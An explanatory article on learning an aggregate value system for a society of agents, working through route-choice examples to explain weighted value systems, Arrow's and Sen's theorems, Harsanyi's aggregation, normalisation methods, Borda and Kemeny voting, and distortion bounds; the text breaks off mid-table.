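# Learning an Aggregate Value System for a Society of Agents

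## What is a value system, and what would it mean to learn one for a society?

In artificial intelligence research, a value system is an agent's ranking of its options, based on a set of values and how much each value matters to that agent. A value is a named standard for judging options, such as safety, comfort or efficiency. Two people with different value systems can agree about which of two roads is safer and which is faster, but take different roads because one cares more about safety. An *aggregate value system* is a single value system meant to represent every member of a society. Learning one means inferring it from data about the members, such as their choices or survey answers, instead of having an engineer write it down.

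Learning a society's value system is a problem in multiagent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how multiple decision-makers interact. In this field, an "agent" can be a person or software acting on a person's behalf. The experiments use simulated agents or human survey respondents, so their results do not describe AI agents in commercial use.

An aggregate value system might be useful in public decision-making. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) uses the example of participatory budgets, in which residents propose projects and vote on how a city should spend a fixed sum. The Paris budget of 2023 drew 137,622 voters, about 6.5 per cent of residents, and empirical studies have found that low turnout skews the results towards wealthier citizens. A good model of what the whole population values could offset some of that skew.

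### A choice between two routes

The definitions come from Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The starting point is a list of values. Each value is only a label until someone defines it for a particular domain. An *alignment function* does this for one value by giving every option a number for how much it promotes that value. The *grounding* is the set of alignment functions, one for each value.

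The paper's running example is a car trip. The values are efficiency, measured by travel time, and sustainability, measured by fuel consumption. Both scores are negative, and a trip that takes less time or fuel has a score closer to zero, which is better. The driver gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Score with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
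| e1: short trip through the congested centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| e2: slightly slower trip by highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The score for e1, the short route, is 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6, and the score for e2, the highway, is 2 × (−2.1) + 1 × (−1.2) = −5.4. The driver therefore prefers e2, even though e1 does better on efficiency, the value that matters more to the driver. The highway is 0.3 worse on efficiency, which becomes 0.6 after weighting, but 0.8 better on sustainability. Some other models rank options by the most important value and use the second only to break ties. Under such a model, the driver would choose e1. With a weighted sum, the driver prefers e1 only if efficiency has more than 8/3 (about 2.67) times the weight of sustainability, as it does with weights (3, 1).

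The driver's *value system* is the ranking itself, here e2 above e1. The ranking can include ties, which makes it a weak order. The *value system function* is a numerical function that reproduces the ranking, here "twice the efficiency plus the sustainability". Many functions reproduce the same ranking, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call such functions equivalent. By convention the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so (2, 1) becomes (2/3, 1/3). The scores become about −1.87 and −1.80, and the ranking doesn't change.

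Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result of the sum depends on the units of the alignment functions, so "twice as important" only means something relative to the scales on which the values are measured. Suppose, in their example, someone measures travel time in units half the size, so that the efficiency figures double to −3.6 and −4.2, and leaves the weights at (2, 1). The scores are now −9.2 for e1 and −9.6 for e2, and the short route wins, although the roads and the driver are the same. In their route simulation, which covers sustainability, comfort and efficiency, the researchers bring the costs to similar scales by dividing each one by its total on the costliest path.

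The model also rests on ethical assumptions. It scores options by how far they promote each value and cannot represent a rule that forbids an option outright. A gain on one value can make up for a loss on another at a fixed rate, and the model excludes agents who want to see some value demoted. It is doubtful that people reason this way, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that fast intuition drives most moral judgement. They reply that the function only has to reproduce the outcomes of human deliberation precisely enough, however people actually reach them. They present this as a hypothesis they have yet to test in real-world settings.

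### From scores to comparisons, and from single choices to sequences

*Ordinal* information covers only order, such as the fact that the driver ranks e2 above e1. *Cardinal* information also covers the relative size of differences, such as the fact that the step from e1 up to e2 is half as large as the step from e2 up to a third route.

A program that tries to learn a value system doesn't usually get to see anyone's scores. It sees comparisons, in which a person prefers this option to that one. The usual bridge between the two is the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into a probability of preferring one. If A(e) is the score of option e, the probability of preferring e to e′ is

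p(e, e′) = exp A(e) / (exp A(e) + exp A(e′)).

For the driver, e2 scores 0.2 higher than e1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55. Equal scores give exactly 0.5, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap widens. To learn the scores, the program adjusts them until the predicted probabilities match the comparisons in the data as closely as possible.

The scale of the scores affects the probability but not the ranking. With the weights (2/3, 1/3), the gap between the routes is only 0.067 and the probability drops to about 0.52, although the driver's ranking is the same. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use this sensitivity when they learn alignment functions, treating the formula's output as a deterministic measure of how strongly one option beats the other.

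So far each route has counted as a single option. A real driver decides at every junction, and the standard way to describe that is a *Markov decision process*. A *state* is the agent's situation, such as the stretch of road the car is on. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as turning onto a particular next stretch. The state and the action determine the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, here a whole trip.

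A *reward* is a number attached to taking a given action in a given state. Each value has its own reward, and the list of these rewards is the *reward vector*. A trajectory's alignment with a value is the sum of that value's rewards over the trajectory. Suppose e1 consists of three stretches of road whose rewards for efficiency and sustainability are (−0.5, −0.6), (−0.7, −0.9) and (−0.6, −0.5). They add up to −1.8 and −2.0, as before. Applying the driver's weights to each stretch separately gives −1.6, −2.3 and −1.7, which add up to −5.6, the score of the whole trip.

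The two calculations agree because the value system function is a weighted sum. With a non-linear function, the score of the trip would generally differ from the sum of the scores of its parts. This is a large part of why researchers like weighted sums, which turn the driver's whole value system into one ordinary reward per step that standard algorithms can use.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. An agent that acts on its value system follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. Sometimes a *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement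 Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.99 in a simulated driving task because the task's episodes differ greatly in length.

### Combining values and combining people

Researchers use the word "aggregation" for two different operations that are easy to confuse. *Aggregation over values* combines an option's alignments with efficiency, sustainability and any other relevant values into one agent's score for that option. Abia Alonso and colleagues define *aggregation over agents* as a function that takes the value systems of a society's n citizens and returns one consensus value system.

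A second driver in the example counts efficiency four times as much as sustainability. The normalised weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the scores are −1.84 for e1 and −1.92 for e2, so this driver prefers the short route. Aggregation over values is now complete for both drivers, but nothing so far determines which route they should take if they share a car. Averaging their weights would give roughly (0.73, 0.27) and favour e1 by less than 0.01. Other rules are possible, and the choice of rule would decide the route.

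*Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) divides value inference into three steps. The first is *identification*, finding the values that are relevant to a given context. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of traffic planning, where security is relevant and tradition isn't. The second is *estimation*, in which researchers infer each person's value system from behaviour, including the reasons people give for their choices. The third is *aggregation*, which combines the individual value systems into one for the society.

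Mistakes can enter at any of these points, as Liscio and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary citizen named Amber. She takes part in an online consultation about COVID-19 regulations, and the software estimates a value system for her that is far from the aggregate. The list of values might have left out what she cares about, or the software might have misread her behaviour. Amber might also deny that she differs from the societal value system, in which case the aggregation needs another look. But a person can really be far from the aggregate, and the distance alone isn't enough to tell that case from the others.

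The scheme doesn't exactly match the definitions above. Liscio and colleagues describe value systems as rankings of values, such as freedom above safety, whereas Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues rank options. The difference matters because a driver who ranks efficiency above sustainability could still prefer either of the two routes, depending on how much more efficiency matters to the driver and how much the routes differ on each value.

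Value inference also has no step for learning what the values mean, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out in their paper on sequential decisions. They treat learning a grounding as a separate problem, which they call value learning. The gap could be serious for a society, because people may use the same word for different things. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence. An aggregation method that accepts both meanings has to merge the meanings as well as the priorities, and may produce a version of security that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that it can be better to split the label into "personal security" and "public security", after which the disagreement becomes an ordinary difference in weights.

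Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mostly avoid the difficulty by assuming a grounding that everyone in the society more or less shares. They think this assumption is reasonable for some values in medicine, such as patient autonomy. They concede that it can fail for fairness, which may mean balanced give and take in one setting and an equal division of work in another, and that it may not hold at all in a multicultural society. Without a shared grounding, a comparison of two people's weights is hard to interpret because the weights apply to different things.

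### One value system or several

The aggregation method that most of these researchers refer to, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, produces a single value system for a society. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) describes the method as flexible, since a parameter moves the result between a utilitarian consensus and an egalitarian one, but objects that agents cannot reject the result. A single consensus may also represent people poorly where their priorities diverge. Liscio and colleagues had already raised a similar worry, that a consensus in the middle might not represent any individual if people cluster around several positions.

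The alternative is a *social value system*, which Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, define as a family of value systems on a shared grounding, together with an assignment of each agent to one of them. The number of value systems, L, can range from one to the number of agents. At L = 1 the whole society has one value system, which is the most concise description. When L equals the number of agents, each agent can keep its own, which represents individuals best but hardly summarises the society. For the two drivers, L can only be 1 or 2. A single joint value system must get at least one of them wrong about the routes, while two value systems give no joint answer.

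In larger societies, the interesting cases lie between these extremes, and the 2025 paper looks for them by clustering agents with similar preferences. Aggregation is still necessary within any group of more than one member, because a single value system must represent people who may disagree. A city with one budget must also settle on one allocation, however many value systems describe its residents.

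In the conclusions of the 2026 article that contains the two-route example, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe what they consider an obvious approach for societies, which is to learn an aggregation function over the individual agents' value systems. The techniques would be similar to those they use to combine values within one agent. For a single agent, they first learn the alignment functions, then use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from observed behaviour, to find the weights under which a simulated agent would act as the observed one did.

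For a society, the agents would take the place of the values. Each agent's value system function would supply one input, and the program would look for a function that combines these scores into a single social score. In the simplest version, it would learn one weight per agent. This is a natural way to fill in the details, but the article doesn't give them. It describes the proposal in two sentences under future work, without an algorithm or an experiment. It also leaves open whose behaviour the program should learn from. For a single driver, the data are the driver's own trips, but a society as a whole has no trips to learn from.

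In 2026, in the paper with Vamplew, the same group extended its work on societies to sequential decisions, but it learned separate value systems for clusters of simulated agents. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write that learning a function to merge all the agents' value systems into one "would require a cardinal representation of each agent's value system". However, they define a value system as a ranking. The driver's ranking puts e2 above e1 but doesn't include the numbers −5.4 and −5.6, so a social function couldn't use them.

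## Why does combining value systems take more than rankings?

An obvious way to supply the missing scores is to pick some function that reproduces each agent's ranking and add those functions together. The result then depends on which functions the program picks. Step by step, the argument is:

1. An agent's value system is a ranking of options.
2. Many functions reproduce the same ranking.
3. Swapping one of these functions for another can change which option has the highest sum.
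4. So the agents' rankings don't determine which option has the highest sum.

Premises 1 and 2 come from the definitions already given. Premise 3 takes an example.

### Three travellers in one car

Ana, Ben and Carla have to share a car and can take either e1, the short route through the centre, or e2, the highway. They agree on the alignments, which are still (−1.8, −2.0) for e1 and (−2.1, −1.2) for e2. Ana and Ben each put a weight of 0.8 on efficiency and 0.2 on sustainability, while Carla puts 0.1 on efficiency and 0.9 on sustainability.

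| Traveller | Weights (efficiency, sustainability) | Score of e1 | Score of e2 | Gain from e2 over e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.84 | −1.92 | −0.08 |
| Ben | (0.8, 0.2) | −1.84 | −1.92 | −0.08 |
| Carla | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.98 | −1.29 | +0.69 |
| Sum | | −5.66 | −5.13 | +0.53 |

Ana and Ben prefer e1 and Carla prefers e2, so e1 wins a majority vote. But e2 has the higher sum, because Carla gains more than four times what Ana and Ben lose combined.

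Multiplying Carla's function by 0.1 changes her scores to −0.198 and −0.129. She still prefers e2, so by definition her value system is unchanged. But her gain shrinks to 0.069, and the three gains now add up to −0.091, so e1 wins. Any multiplier below about 0.23 has the same effect.

A result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, helps explain why the vote and the sum disagree. With only two options, maximising the sum is the same as weighting each person's vote by their stake, meaning the difference the outcome makes to them. An ordinary majority vote treats all stakes as equal. In the table, Carla's stake is between eight and nine times Ana's. The whole dispute is about whether Carla really has that much more at stake, and the three rankings contain no evidence about that.

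Multiplying Carla's function by 0.1 would mean she cares less if her scores measured something real on a scale she shared with Ana and Ben. But when a value system is defined as a ranking, the scores only represent that ranking, so the multiplication changes their units and not Carla's values. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, separate a genuine change in someone's well-being from a change in the scale that represents it, a distinction they argue is missing from the standard framework of social choice theory.

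### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

Perhaps the sum is the wrong rule, and a cleverer one could work on the rankings directly. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what any such rule can do. It concerns five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Ordering:** the social ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so if a is at least as good as b, and b at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c.
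- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone strictly prefers a to b, society does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** how society ranks a against b depends only on how each person ranks a against b.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single person whose strict preferences always become society's.

No rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least two people and at least three options. If the travellers have only two routes, majority voting meets every condition, but the theorem applies once there is a third.

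Universal domain is arguably too strong a requirement for these agents. They share a grounding and give no value a negative weight, so none of them will prefer a route that is worse on both efficiency and sustainability. An aggregation rule therefore doesn't need to handle rankings with that preference. How much this helps depends on the number of values and the options available.

Another response is to ask each person for more than a ranking. Suppose every traveller supplies a cardinal function, but nobody can compare one traveller's numbers with another's. If W is Carla's function, then aW + b carries the same information for any positive a and any b, and the choice of a and b can differ for Ana and Ben. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility still holds under these assumptions.

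Independence allows the rule to use only two numbers per person when it compares two routes. On a scale with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, two numbers show only which is larger. A suitable a and b will turn Carla's −1.98 and −1.29 into 0 and 1, or into 0 and 1,000. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) note in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, it takes at least three measurements to compare gains meaningfully. Weakening independence so that the rule can look at three or four options at a time does not help. Using an argument by Blau, they show that any such version is equivalent to the version for pairs, as long as it covers fewer than all the options.

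Sen's result applies directly to the proposal to learn an aggregation function over agents. A sum needs the cardinal representation that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues call for, but that isn't enough. The designers also need a way to compare the agents' numbers with each other, or they have to give up one of Arrow's other conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information of this kind the most promising way out of Arrow's result.

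### What the sum, maximin and the Nash product need

Most of this literature is about well-being, whereas a value system function measures how far an option meets an agent's standards, but the mathematics is the same for both. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002) use the term "evaluation functions" in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* to avoid committing to one interpretation.

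The two main kinds of comparison between people are comparisons of gains, such as "Carla gains more from e2 than Ana loses", and comparisons of levels, such as "Carla is worse off under e1 than Ana is under e2". Someone who can make one kind of comparison can't necessarily make the other.

Choosing by the sum of scores requires comparing only how much each person gains from one option over the other. If Carla adds 1 to both her scores, both totals rise by 1 and e2 still wins by 0.53. *Maximin*, which picks the option whose lowest individual score is highest, requires comparing the levels of people's scores. In the original table, the lowest score is −1.98 for e1 and −1.92 for e2, so maximin selects e2. After Carla adds 1 to her scores, the lowest score is Ana's −1.84 for e1 and Ben's −1.92 for e2, so maximin selects e1.

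A rescaling can also change the sum's choice without changing maximin's. For example, one that applies equally to all three travellers could leave every score up to −1.84 as it is and shrink any distance above −1.84 to a hundredth of its size. Carla's −1.29 becomes about −1.83, so e2's total falls to about −5.67 and e1 wins with −5.66. The order of the scores, within and across travellers, stays the same, so maximin still selects e2.

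Two theorems in the 1977 paper by d'Aspremont and Gevers show how the available comparisons can determine which rule a planner can use. Suppose a rule satisfies independence, treats people the same whatever their names, and meets a strong Pareto principle, under which society prefers any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the planner can compare gains but not levels, the only such rule is the sum. If the planner can compare levels but not gains, the only such rule is *leximin*, which is maximin with ties broken by the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. This second result also requires that people who are indifferent between all options have no influence, and that the rule isn't the reverse of leximin, which puts the best-off first. So a planner who chooses between the sum and leximin is also choosing which comparisons to treat as meaningful.

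The *Nash product* needs neither comparison. It multiplies the agents' gains over a fixed fallback option. Suppose the fallback is a back road that scores −2.5 on both values, so all three travellers score it −2.5. Then e1 gives gains of 0.66, 0.66 and 0.52, with a product of about 0.23, and e2 gives gains of 0.58, 0.58 and 1.21, with a product of about 0.41. Multiplying Carla's function by 0.1 cuts both products to a tenth, so e2 still wins.

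This works because the rule breaks independence, letting a third option, the fallback, affect how society ranks the other two. If the fallback road instead scores −1.9 on efficiency and −2.1 on sustainability, the products are 0.001 for e1 and about 0.0003 for e2, and e1 wins. The travellers must now agree on the fallback instead of on units. The rule also gives no ranking for options that someone considers no better than the fallback (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002).

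| Rule | Information needed from each agent | Comparison needed between agents | Changes that never alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Cardinal | Gains, on a common unit | Adding a different constant to each agent's scores, or multiplying everyone's scores by the same positive number |
| Maximin | Ordinal | Levels | Any increasing transformation that is the same for everyone |
| Nash product with a fixed fallback | Cardinal | None, but everyone must use the same fallback option | Multiplying each agent's scores by a different positive number, or adding a different constant to them |

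### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reached a sum by another path, without assuming any comparison between people. His theorem is about lotteries, such as tossing a coin between e1 and e2. Suppose each agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard consistency conditions for choice under risk. Then agent j has a function uⱼ such that j always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of uⱼ. This function is cardinal, because fixing its zero and its unit fixes all its other values. Suppose that society's preferences satisfy the same axioms, with a function U. Suppose finally that whenever every agent is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every option e,

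U(e) = a₁u₁(e) + … + aₙuₙ(e) + b.

If society also finds a lottery at least as good whenever every agent does, some set of non-negative weights will work.

The proof uses linear algebra. For two lotteries, let d(e) be the difference between the probabilities they give to option e. The difference in agent j's expected utility is the sum of d(e)uⱼ(e) over all options, which is linear in d. Society's difference is also linear in d and, by assumption, is zero whenever all the agents' differences are zero. A linear function that is zero wherever n other linear functions are all zero must be a weighted sum of those n. Society's utility can also include a constant b because the differences in probability add up to zero, so adding a constant to every option's utility never affects a comparison.

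Harsanyi's result is consistent with Arrow's theorem. Harsanyi takes one set of preferences as given and doesn't ask how the weights should change if the agents' preferences were different, so Arrow's independence condition doesn't apply.

For the same reason, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. If we treat the travellers' scores as their von Neumann-Morgenstern functions, a society with weights (1, 1, 1) picks e2 and a society with weights (1, 1, 0.1) picks e1, yet both satisfy every assumption. Giving Carla a weight of 0.1 is the same as multiplying her function by 0.1. A program that learns one weight per agent would therefore learn a mixture of how much each agent counts and which unit it happened to use for that agent, and it couldn't separate the two without more information.

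Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism. The function uⱼ only represents an agent's choices under risk. Suppose an agent's well-being from an option is some positive number w, and the agent is cautious enough about risk for uⱼ to equal the square root of w. Adding up the u's then means adding up square roots of well-being. This is a respectable way to give extra weight to gains by the badly off, but utilitarianism adds up well-being itself.

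Harsanyi's defenders can reply that no separate scale of well-being exists, and that "twice as large a gain" gets its meaning from the trade-offs people accept under risk. Or they can drop the word "utilitarian" and keep the result, since society still has to maximise a weighted sum of the u's, whatever those measure. The second reply seems good enough for an aggregate value system, because the formula matters more there than whether it is called utilitarian.

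One version of the objection is harder to dismiss here, because a program that learns weights from choices between definite routes has no evidence about risk. Carla's weighted sum gives a coin toss between e1 and e2 a score of −1.635, halfway between her scores for the two routes. If she prefers a guaranteed route with a score of −1.70 to the coin toss, her weighted sum isn't her von Neumann-Morgenstern function, and Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to add it to anyone else's. In their sequential model, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that agents maximise the expected total of their weighted rewards, so they in effect assume that the two functions coincide.

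### What a shared grounding contributes

Arrow and Sen assume nothing about where a ranking comes from, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume a shared grounding and linear weights. Together, these assumptions let a program extract cardinal information from a ranking.

Carla's preference for e2 over e1 shows only that her weight on efficiency is below 8/11, or about 0.73. Each additional pair of routes can narrow that range, and a tie gives the exact weight. Ana is indifferent between e1 and a route that is 0.3 worse on efficiency and 1.2 better on sustainability, because 0.8 × 0.3 and 0.2 × 1.2 both equal 0.24. A program can infer from that tie alone that she weights efficiency four times as heavily as sustainability. With m values, m − 1 independent ties determine all the ratios between weights. A ranking over a rich enough set of options therefore determines an agent's weights up to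 a common positive factor.

The relative gaps between Ana's scores depend on the linear model as well as her ranking. Cubing all her scores would change those gaps but keep the ranking exactly the same, so her ranking gives no reason to prefer the weighted sum to its cube. The researchers prefer the weighted sum because they have assumed that value systems have this form.

The options must also be varied enough to reveal an agent's weights, and in the researchers' simulated road network they weren't. Roads with higher speeds tend to have lower fuel consumption, so sustainability and efficiency mostly rise and fall together. One simulated agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the program learned weights of 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. The learned function was still an excellent model of the agent's driving. It agreed with the original on 95 per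 cent of comparisons between routes, and the routes it led to had nearly the same average alignments. But averaging the learned weights across a society would count a concern for sustainability that this agent doesn't have.

If the options are rich enough and the linear model is correct, Ana's function is c × (4 × efficiency + sustainability), where c is some unknown positive number, and Ben's and Carla's functions have unknown factors of their own. The shared grounding doesn't help to find these factors. It ensures that all three travellers agree that e2 is 0.8 units better on sustainability, but it doesn't determine how much a unit of sustainability matters to Carla compared with Ana.

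Making each agent's weights sum to one gives every agent a definite function, but it is a convention. With these weights, an option that is better by one unit on every value scores exactly one point higher for every agent. Adding up the agents' functions therefore relies on the assumption, which nobody has measured, that all agents gain equally from a one-unit improvement on every value. Averaging the weights relies on the same assumption, since it produces the same ranking.

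The assumption also changes whenever somebody changes the units of the alignments. Suppose a programmer converts the sustainability scores from millilitres of fuel per some fixed distance to litres. They shrink to −0.002 for e1 and −0.0012 for e2. To preserve every traveller's ranking of all possible routes, the program multiplies the sustainability weights by 1,000 and then rescales each person's weights to sum to one again. Ana's become about (0.004, 0.996) and Carla's about (0.0001, 0.9999). In ten-thousandths, the gains from e2 are now −3.98 for Ana, −3.98 for Ben and +7.67 for Carla. They add up to −0.3, so e1 wins. The margin is tiny, but its sign has reversed, even though nobody's ranking of any pair of routes has changed and everybody's weights still sum to one.

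### Normalisation as an answer to the problem of units

A more principled approach is to set each agent's unit by a statistical feature of that agent's own scores. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares several such methods. It focuses mainly on a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and has to weigh the theories against each other, but Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too.

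*Range normalisation* gives each agent's worst option a score of 0 and the best a score of 1:

normalised score of e = (score of e − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Adding up the results gives a rule that economists call relative utilitarianism. *Variance normalisation* instead divides each agent's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their average, so that everyone's scores have the same variance.

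Both methods cancel any factor that multiplies an agent's function. Multiplying Carla's scores by 0.1 makes no difference, and neither does converting millilitres to litres, as long as the weights adjust to preserve her ranking. However, the result now depends on the set of options. If the set contains only e1 and e2, both methods give all three travellers equal stakes, so the sum becomes a majority vote and e1 wins.

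A third option, e3, is a long detour that scores −3.0 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability. All three travellers rank it last, but adding it changes the winner from e1 to e2 under both range and variance normalisation. With range normalisation, Ana and Ben each give e1 a score of 1 and e2 about 0.92, while Carla gives e1 about 0.15 and e2 a score of 1. The totals are about 2.15 for e1 and 2.83 for e2. The winner changes because the detour stretches Ana's and Ben's ranges much more than Carla's, which shrinks the gap between e1 and e2 in Ana's and Ben's normalised scores.

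Arrow made this criticism of relative utilitarianism. In their 2002 chapter, d'Aspremont and Gevers reply that it loses its force if the set always contains the worst outcome each person can imagine, since nothing added later could lower the bottom of anyone's scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take a similar approach, distinguishing *narrow* methods, which normalise afresh for each decision, from *broad* methods, which normalise once over all the decisions that might come up. Narrow methods can recommend A over B, B over C and then C over A. They also give every agent the same stake in every decision, even one that hardly matters to some of them. Broad methods avoid both problems, but someone has to specify which options might come up and how likely each is. For the travellers, that means a probability for every trip they might take together.

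With linear weights and a shared grounding, it is easy to see how the mix of trips enters. If σₑ and σₛ are the standard deviations of efficiency and sustainability over all the trips, and k is their covariance, an agent with weight w on efficiency has scores with a variance of

w²σₑ² + (1 − w)²σₛ² + 2w(1 − w)k.

If both values have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently, this gives standard deviations of about 0.82 for Ana and 0.91 for Carla. The normalised gains from e2 are about −0.10, −0.10 and +0.76, so e2 wins comfortably. A different mix of trips would give different units. Weights that sum to one give every possible agent the same variance without normalisation only if the two values have equal spread and are perfectly correlated, and in that case nobody could recover the weights from a ranking.

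Range and variance normalisation can weight agents differently when their scores are distributed differently. Suppose one agent scores 50 of 100 options as acceptable (1) and the other 50 as unacceptable (0). Each of the other agents scores one option 0, one option 1, 49 options 0.45 and 49 options 0.55. Every agent's range is 1. Now suppose the first agent prefers y to x by 1, and the others prefer x to y by 0.1. Outweighing the first agent takes eleven of the others under range normalisation but only two under variance normalisation, because the first agent's standard deviation is 0.5 and theirs is only about 0.09.

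Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject range normalisation for this reason. In their example, Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1 per cent confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. On the utilitarian theory, the best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. Under range normalisation, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

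Sen had doubted that any choice here could avoid being arbitrary. He suggested that it would be just as fair to set each person's worst option to 0 and make the scores of all the options sum to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer that this gives someone who finds most options good and a few terrible less influence than their mirror image, someone who finds most options bad and a few wonderful. They judge methods by a *principle of equal say*, on which theories (or people) with equal standing should get equal influence over decisions, and they make the principle precise in two ways. Range and variance normalisation both satisfy reasonable axioms on one version, but of the methods they study, only variance normalisation does so on both, so they tentatively prefer it. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with them on the problem, says that in a certain sense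 the search for a principled method failed. It adds that no normalisation satisfies both the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives without making someone a dictator, and that none is safe from people who lie about their preferences.

It also matters what a normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three possible aims: to find out how people's utilities really compare, to adjust a real comparison for fairness, or to reach an equitable agreement when there is no fact about how they compare. Variance normalisation is hard to believe as a discovery about Carla, because the spread of her scores over possible trips isn't evidence of how much she cares about travel. It is easier to defend as a fair procedure. The objection to equal say that nobody can be unfair to a moral theory doesn't apply here, because Ana, Ben and Carla are people, and a rule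 can be unfair to them. But if Carla really had almost nine times as much at stake as Ana, giving them an equal say would hide that.

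## What can be achieved with rankings alone?

Committees and electorates often make collective choices from rankings, without asking anyone for numbers. Arrow's theorem allows this, but implies that any rule for three or more options must break at least one of five conditions. Some widely used rules break only independence. Whether a society needs cardinal information therefore depends on what it wants its aggregate value system to achieve.

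### Borda and Kemeny

The *Borda count* gives an option m − k points each time an agent ranks it k-th out of m options, then orders the options by total points. The *Kemeny rule* counts the pairs of options that a possible ranking orders differently from each agent, and selects the ranking with the lowest total across all agents.

Suppose seven commuters rank three routes:

| Commuters | First | Second | Third |
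|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 2 | c | a | b |

Borda gives a 8 points, b 7 and c 6. Kemeny produces the same order, with 8 disagreements, while the next-best rankings have 10. Suppose roadworks start on b and all seven commuters move it to the bottom. Nobody changes their mind about a and c, and four of the seven still prefer c to a. But Borda now puts c first, with 11 points to 10 for a, and Kemeny also puts c first. Both rules therefore violate independence. They satisfy Arrow's other four conditions, although Kemeny needs a way to break ties between equally good rankings.

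Kemeny and Borda can also disagree. For example, three of five agents might rank the routes a, b, c, while the other two rank them b, c, a. A majority then prefers a to each of the other routes, and Kemeny puts a first, but Borda puts b first, with 7 points to a's 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known failure of Borda, which can pass over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Borda's choice can still be defended, since two agents rank a last and none ranks b last.

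A society needs only its members' rankings, without scores, to find the ranking that disagrees with them on the fewest pairs of options. The obstacle is computation, because even ten options have 3,628,800 possible rankings.

### How much total utility can a rule lose?

Cardinal information matters again when the goal is the highest total utility. A rule that sees only rankings will sometimes miss the best option, and *distortion* measures how badly. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, credit the definition to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. For a rule f,

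distortion(f) = the largest possible value of (highest total utility of any option) / (total utility of the option f chooses),

where the maximum is over all the utilities the agents might have.

Suppose 50 of 100 people prefer a to b and the other 50 prefer b to a. The rankings give no reason to favour either option, so suppose a rule that sees only the rankings chooses a. The supporters of a may value both options at about 0.5, while the supporters of b value b at 1 and a at 0. Total utility is then about 25 for a and 75 for b, a ratio of 3. Choosing b would be no safer, because the utilities could be the other way round. Tossing a coin gives an expected total of 50 and cuts the ratio to 1.5, which is why many results in this field concern rules that return a lottery over options.

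The bounds depend heavily on what the utilities are allowed to be:

| What the rule uses and returns | Assumption about utilities | Lowest achievable distortion with m options |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings; one winner | Non-negative, and each agent's sum to 1 | Proportional to m² |
| Rankings; a lottery | Non-negative, and each agent's sum to 1 | Roughly proportional to √m |
| Rankings; one winner | Costs that behave like distances | 3, whatever m is |
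| One noisy comparison per agent; a lottery | Between 0 and 1, with the same noise level for everyone | About β/2 for large β, whatever m is (β is explained below) |

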